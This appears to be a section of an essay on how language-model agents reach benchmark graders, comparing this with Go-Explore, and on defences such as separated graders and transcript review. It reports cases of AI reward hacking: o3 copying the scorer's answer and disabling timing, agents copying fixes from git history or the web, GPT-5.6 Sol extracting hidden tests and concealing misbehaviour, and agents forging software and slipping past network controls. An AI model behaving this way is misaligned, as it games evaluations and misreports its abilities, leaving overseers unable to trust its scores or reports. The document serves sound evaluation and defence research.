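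## Is a language-model agent that reaches the grader doing the same thing?

A language-model agent that reaches its grader does so during the scored run, while Go-Explore restored emulator states only in training. Readers of either score may wrongly assume that the system had no special access. But Go-Explore's policies got their test scores by playing the game, while an agent that copies an answer or alters the scoring program may not have done the task.

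### How a coding test works

The best-documented cases come from coding tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the model receives only the project's code from before the fix and the text of the bug report. It then has to change the code to fix the bug.

The code sits in a container with the tools needed to run it. A harness passes the model's commands to the container and returns the output, so the agent can read files, run programs and edit the code. For scoring, the designers also need a reference solution (usually the project developers' own fix), hidden tests and a scoring program. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring program that adds the hidden tests to the agent's version of the code, runs them and reads the results. Some tests must change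 from failing to passing, and others must keep passing to show that the agent has not broken anything.

An Atari agent can only choose among 18 joystick actions, so it cannot access the emulator's memory unless a researcher lets it. A coding agent can run almost any command in its container. If grading state is stored there too, the agent can reach it with the same tools it needs for the task. The agent's code can also affect grading after the agent stops working, because the scoring program usually has to run that code to test it.

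| Where the grading state lies | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Version history, stored software packages or a public website | Copy the reference solution |
| Test files, or messages that the harness sends after a failed attempt | Learn what the tests expect |
| The scoring program's memory | Return an answer that the program has already computed |
| Tests, settings and tools that the scoring program uses | Change what counts as a pass |
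| The test report | Record a pass that did not happen |

In its list of shortcuts in software tasks, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly separates looking up a fix from tampering with the tests or the harness. An agent that looks up a fix learns hidden facts, as an Atari agent does when it reads the console's memory. Tampering changes the score itself, as the hypothetical program did when it wrote a larger number into the bytes holding Joe's points.

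Many widely used test systems leave some of these routes open. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line, runs its tests in the container the agent has just used. SWE-bench's own harness uses a fresh container but reads the result from a log that the agent's code can influence.

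### A model that took the scorer's answer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) was one of the first detailed accounts of such behaviour in leading models. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

In one of METR's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a small program for a graphics processor. The scoring program computed the correct answer, ran and timed o3's program, and compared the two results. In one run, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. The program also switched off a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. Comments in o3's code described the shortcut.

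METR counted such behaviour in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and HCAST, a larger and more varied set of mostly software tasks.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel (RE-Bench) | 6 of 24 | Copying the scorer's answer |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest (RE-Bench) | 12 of 28 | Replacing the scorer's verdict |
| Optimize LLM Foundry (RE-Bench) | 21 of 21 | Computing the result in advance to seem fast |
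| All RE-Bench tasks | 39 of 128 | |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 | |

Probably fewer than 39 of the RE-Bench runs reached grading state. More than half of the 39 come from Optimize LLM Foundry, where the example in the table exploits a weakness in the task without touching the scorer, much as Joe used the treasure room bug to collect gems with legal moves. METR also counted runs of the Rust task in which o3 tried to read answers that did not exist.

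o3's reward-hacking rate was about 41 times as high on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests this is because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to it. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different harness, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from seeing the scoring function.

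Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried five versions of the instructions for Optimize LLM Foundry, 20 times each, and checked whether o3's first response contained a plan to reward hack. With the original instructions, 16 responses did. That rose to 19 when METR asked for methods the designer likely intended, stayed at 16 with "Please do not cheat", and fell to 14 with "Please do not reward hack". A difference of two in 20 trials could easily be chance.

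METR also asked o3 whether the plan to take the scorer's answer matched the user's intention, and it answered no in all ten trials. This suggests that the model did not simply misunderstand the task, although an answer given afterwards doesn't show what produced the plan. METR's human testers were paid for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had done anything similar.

### Fixes from the future

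Most software projects record their changes with Git, which keeps each saved change, or commit, in the project's history. To create a task, SWE-bench's designers set a project back to the commit before a bug fix. In 2025, users discovered that some containers still held later commits, including the fix. An agent could therefore read the reference solution with ordinary Git commands. As Dan and colleagues recount, SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, later turned out to have the same leak.

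SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits. Such a leak can be hard to notice because the score looks the same whether an agent wrote a fix or found one. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks used to test the Laguna models had a similar weakness, either in their version history or because agents could find solutions on the web.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Jain measured how much such access mattered. He works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An auditing model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its maximum reasoning setting, without being told which runs had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

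Jain then repeated the test without the version history and with almost no internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Those falls are smaller than the share of copied fixes might suggest. By Jain's figures, Opus 4.8 retrieved a fix in about 400 successful runs, but its score fell by the equivalent of only about 100 tasks, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a leading model that copied published fixes on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub (the website that hosts most of these projects) blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. A reader cannot tell from the score whether an agent that copied an answer could have done the task without it.

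The effect on comparisons between models can be larger. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the usual test and by 6.0 points in the restricted one. About 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared because Opus 4.8's score fell while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. Composer 2.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in the usual test but 3.6 points behind it in the restricted one.

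Copied fixes may not explain all of the drop Jain measured, because removing the whole version history also removes information that a developer would normally have. The size of the gaps also depends on the instructions, since agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. Jain recommends Cursor's benchmark as less vulnerable, but his study is harder to dismiss as marketing because it found that Cursor's own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro.

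### One model, three time horizons

METR's time horizon is a measure of how long a task a model can complete. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. In a simple version of the curve, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

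where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

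| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. With *b* set to 1 for illustration, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete a 20-hour task 36% of the time, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours would complete it 93% of the time.

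Suppose that in ten runs of a task, a model solves it three times, fails twice and cheats successfully five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the researchers discard the runs where it cheated.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the task within the rules. But it understates what the model can do if it could have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. The retests on SWE-Bench Pro show that this can happen, although they may be weak evidence about METR's much longer tasks.

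Discarding the cheating runs works only if the model is about as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

If cheating counts as success, the result measures how often the model can make the scorer record a pass. That may interest computer security researchers, but it doesn't show that the model can do 270 hours of useful software work. The 270-hour estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

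The choice affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The higher estimates would put it far ahead. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

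OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The comparison with Go-Explore

The table compares Go-Explore and three of the agents on the three questions used for the Atari cases, as well as on disclosure and performance without the access.

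| Question | Go-Explore (two-phase) | o3 on METR's speed task | Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the access? | Training program | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| When? | Training | Scored run | Scored run | Scored run |
| What did it reach? | Game dynamics | Correct answer and timing | Published or stored fix | Hidden tests and an expected answer |
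| Who disclosed it? | Its developers, in the announcement | METR, after reviewing runs | Jain, after an audit | METR, with the estimates |
| Does the tested system perform without it? | Yes, in every test game | Not measured | Partly: 73.0% instead of 87.1% | Uncertain: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure |

The agents arguably did the same thing as Go-Explore. In November 2018, the published Atari guidelines didn't settle whether a program could restore states in training. A SWE-bench container likewise let an agent read later commits, though nobody had intended this. In both cases, a system used the operations available to it to get a high score, and people compared that score with those of systems that had not used the same access. RND never restored a state, and Opus 4.6 seems to have gained little from looking up fixes. The same objection therefore applies to both comparisons.

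Go-Explore's developers chose to restore states and described how, so Irpan could list his objections on the day of the announcement. The people who ran Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, had not decided to give it the answers, and they could not have disclosed that it had access to them without first reading the transcripts. Even a careful list of access conditions will be incomplete if the people writing it do not know what their agent can reach.

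Disclosure alone doesn't make a score valid, though it can help readers avoid misleading comparisons. If METR had announced in advance that o3 could read the correct answer, o3's score would still not have measured how fast its program was.

A more important difference is that Go-Explore's networks played every test game without privileged access to the simulator, so the dispute was only about whether the training method deserved credit. The agents reach the grader during the scored run, so that run's score is in doubt.

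The kind of access matters too. Go-Explore still had to make the next jump after restoring a state, but an agent that copies a fix skips the work the test was meant to measure. Among game-playing programs, it most resembles the one the ARC Prize Foundation wrote to score 100% on its public games by replaying human moves.

The agents' shortcuts also differ in what they produce. A copied bug fix still works, so a user who only wanted the bug gone might be satisfied. But copying it doesn't show whether the agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed before. o3's program included an ordinary version of the calculation for use outside the test, but the recorded speed came from the shortcut, so anyone using the program elsewhere would not get that speed.

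Whether an agent "knew" it was cheating affects how far people should trust it with other work, but not what its score measures. An agent that finds the answer by accident while reading a log gets the same uninformative score as one that searches for it.

### Reading ordinary version history

Developers often read a project's history, for example to find out when a bug first appeared or why someone wrote a line a certain way. An agent that reads commits from before the bug report is using information that any developer on the project would have had. But a developer working on the open bug could not have seen commits from after the fix.

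A rule based on dates would handle most cases, but later information can reach an agent in other ways. In one of Jain's examples, the task was to fix a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent ran the copy of jq installed in the container, which was newer than the fix, so the bug did not occur. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution. Running the installed program was normal debugging, and the fault lay in how the designers had built the container.

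The answer also depends on what the score is meant to show. A developer who finds that someone else has already fixed a bug should usually use that fix. A benchmark could legitimately test this skill by leaving the history and the internet open. Jain makes the same point, and asks researchers to decide which ability they want to measure and to report the setup. The 87.1% score fairly measures how often Opus 4.8 can deliver a working fix for an old public bug when the web is available, but it is misleading if readers take it as a measure of how often the agent can work out a fix for a new bug.

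### Restoring a container during a scored run

If an agent can save its container, try a change, run its own tests and restore the container if they fail, it has the same kind of access that the planner UCT had in the Atari emulator. It is using the environment to look ahead, but it has not touched the grading state and still has to work out which change is right. A benchmark can allow this if it does so for every entrant and counts the discarded attempts. Developers have a weaker version of this ability, because Git can undo changes to the code.

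The case changes if the agent can see the official verdict before it restores the container. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing and the agent gets five tries, it has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of passing at least once, and restoring the container lets it hide the failed attempts. Partial feedback has a similar effect. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes one set of coding tasks in which every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests and whether each had passed. An agent that could restore its container could use such messages to work out the tests one by one.

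Restoring an earlier copy of the container could also change the score directly. If the container stores the number of attempts or the time used, restoring it resets those values. The agent has then altered grading state, even if it only meant to undo a mistake in the code. A benchmark that allows restoring therefore has to keep its counters and verdict outside what the agent can restore.

### Training with a readable grader and testing without one

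Of the three hard cases, this one most resembles Go-Explore, because the access is available in training but not in the test. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a language model, in SWE-bench containers that still held later commits. They searched its transcripts for typical commit-history commands and found that it tended to look up the fixes. This measure is rough because developers also use these commands legitimately.

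*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in an early training run on coding tasks with exposed reference code, the model used that code in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. By these figures, an attempt that used the reference code was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. Such a run therefore teaches a model to look for answers. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

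If researchers train a model with a readable grader but test it on new tasks with no answers in reach, the score validly measures what the model can do, as in Go-Explore's case. But restored states gave Go-Explore's network more practice at the game, whereas a model that earns rewards by copying fixes gets less practice at fixing bugs. A readable grader in training could therefore lower the model's score on that test.

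It could also raise the score for the wrong reason. If the training tasks overlap with the test tasks, the model may have memorised the solutions, and closing the container will not remove them. And if the test has a leak that nobody has noticed, the model has already learned to look for such leaks. METR likewise took o3's behaviour on its tests as evidence of what the model had learned to do in training, because the model receives no reward from those tests.

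The access conditions should therefore list any access to the grader during training, but that access doesn't invalidate the test score by itself. The score's validity depends on whether the agent is kept from the grader during the test and whether the test tasks are new to it.

### Removing the answers

The simplest remedy is to keep the answers out of the agent's reach. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent no version history beyond its starting state and copies the scoring criteria into the container only after the agent's turn ends.

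Removing one copy of an answer often leaves another. *Avalon-M1* rebuilt each project so that agents could not reach any commit made after the task's starting point. In an audit after this change, agents fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 sessions on one set of tasks. *Avalon-M1* also found 60 training environments that revealed some form of the reference solution or tests, most often through feedback messages, tool results or error messages.

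Blocking the internet stops this kind of copying, but it can lead to other shortcuts. In an open test by Dan and colleagues, 32 of 642 runs of Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting websites, and 25 of these downloaded the task's own project. After the researchers restricted the container so that it could contact only the model, no agent could retrieve a fix. But some agents could no longer download software the task required, and a few of those forged a version of it.

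A list of permitted websites is less strict, and agents can misuse a permitted site. According to Houlamy and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network controls in July 2026 by exploiting weaknesses in a package server they were allowed to contact. No network rule can remove a fix the model memorised in training, and the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro are older than the models Dan and colleagues tested.

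### Separating the grader

Researchers can also move the scoring out of the agent's container. Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes to the code, apply them to a fresh copy of the project and run the hidden tests there. Changes to other software in the agent's container do not carry over. All the forged software they describe passed in the agent's container and failed in the clean one. But a forgery in the submitted code does carry over, so they also have to inspect the submissions.

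Even in a clean container, the agent's code runs next to the tests and could report a false pass. Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging them. One container runs the submitted code and returns its outputs. A separate program holds the expected answers and checks the outputs against them to decide the result. If the right output is "ace", the submitted code has to produce "ace", and a message reporting a pass has no effect.

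Language-model agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to SplitBench. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, so the conversion hardly changed the grading of ordinary attempts. The same agents also wrote 429 attacks on the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of these attacks and SplitBench accepted none, but this comparison favours SplitBench because the researchers admitted a converted task only after it had rejected every attack written for it.

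A harder test used a model that was told to pass the tasks without solving them. In half of its attempts, it could read the grading code but not the expected answers. Of 307 completed attempts, 64 succeeded:

- 47 exploited weak tests in the original tasks.
- 12 used answers that were already public.
- 3 produced the expected outputs without the code that the task had asked for.
- 2 exploited mistakes in how the agents had converted a task.

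None of the attempts passed because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. But at least 34 of the 180 tasks had tests that accepted unsolved work, which a secure grader can't fix. One task asked for a number in a file, and its test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in that file, so an agent could pass without identifying which number was right.

The attacking model's safeguards stopped another 53 attempts, and the researchers told the model not to try to break out of its container. The result therefore provides little evidence about an agent that can break out. SplitBench also can't grade tasks that set a speed target, so it would not cover the task in which o3 interfered with the timer.

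### Reviewing transcripts

Reviewers can sometimes find shortcuts that the designers did not foresee, because a transcript records what the agent did as well as the result. METR chose which RE-Bench runs to review by hand by looking for unusually high scores. On HCAST, where many tasks have only two possible scores, it had another model read the outputs and flag suspicious ones for review.

METR compared two ways of finding reward hacking, a monitoring model and a search for high scores, on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitoring model found four cases and the search found three. Two of these were the same, so together they found five. If the methods missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the total would be six (3 × 4 / 2), one more than they found. But both methods may miss the same subtle cases, and METR warned that its counts could be far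 too low.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested an auditing agent in a setup that gave another agent a strong incentive to cheat. The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight verdicts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an auditor that agreed with the reviewer only 80% of the time would match all eight verdicts about one time in six. The auditor and the reviewer could also have missed the same cases of cheating.

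Transcripts are also limited as evidence because the agent writes much of what the reviewer reads. Houlamy and colleagues therefore suggest using a monitor's findings to inform people's decisions, not to change scores automatically. In many cases, METR could recognise o3's shortcuts fairly easily because the model described them. By contrast, METR reports that its own observations and OpenAI's incident reports showed GPT-5.6 Sol both cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

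METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating might teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suggested instead using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and fixing them, which would also protect the test from agents whose transcripts nobody has read.
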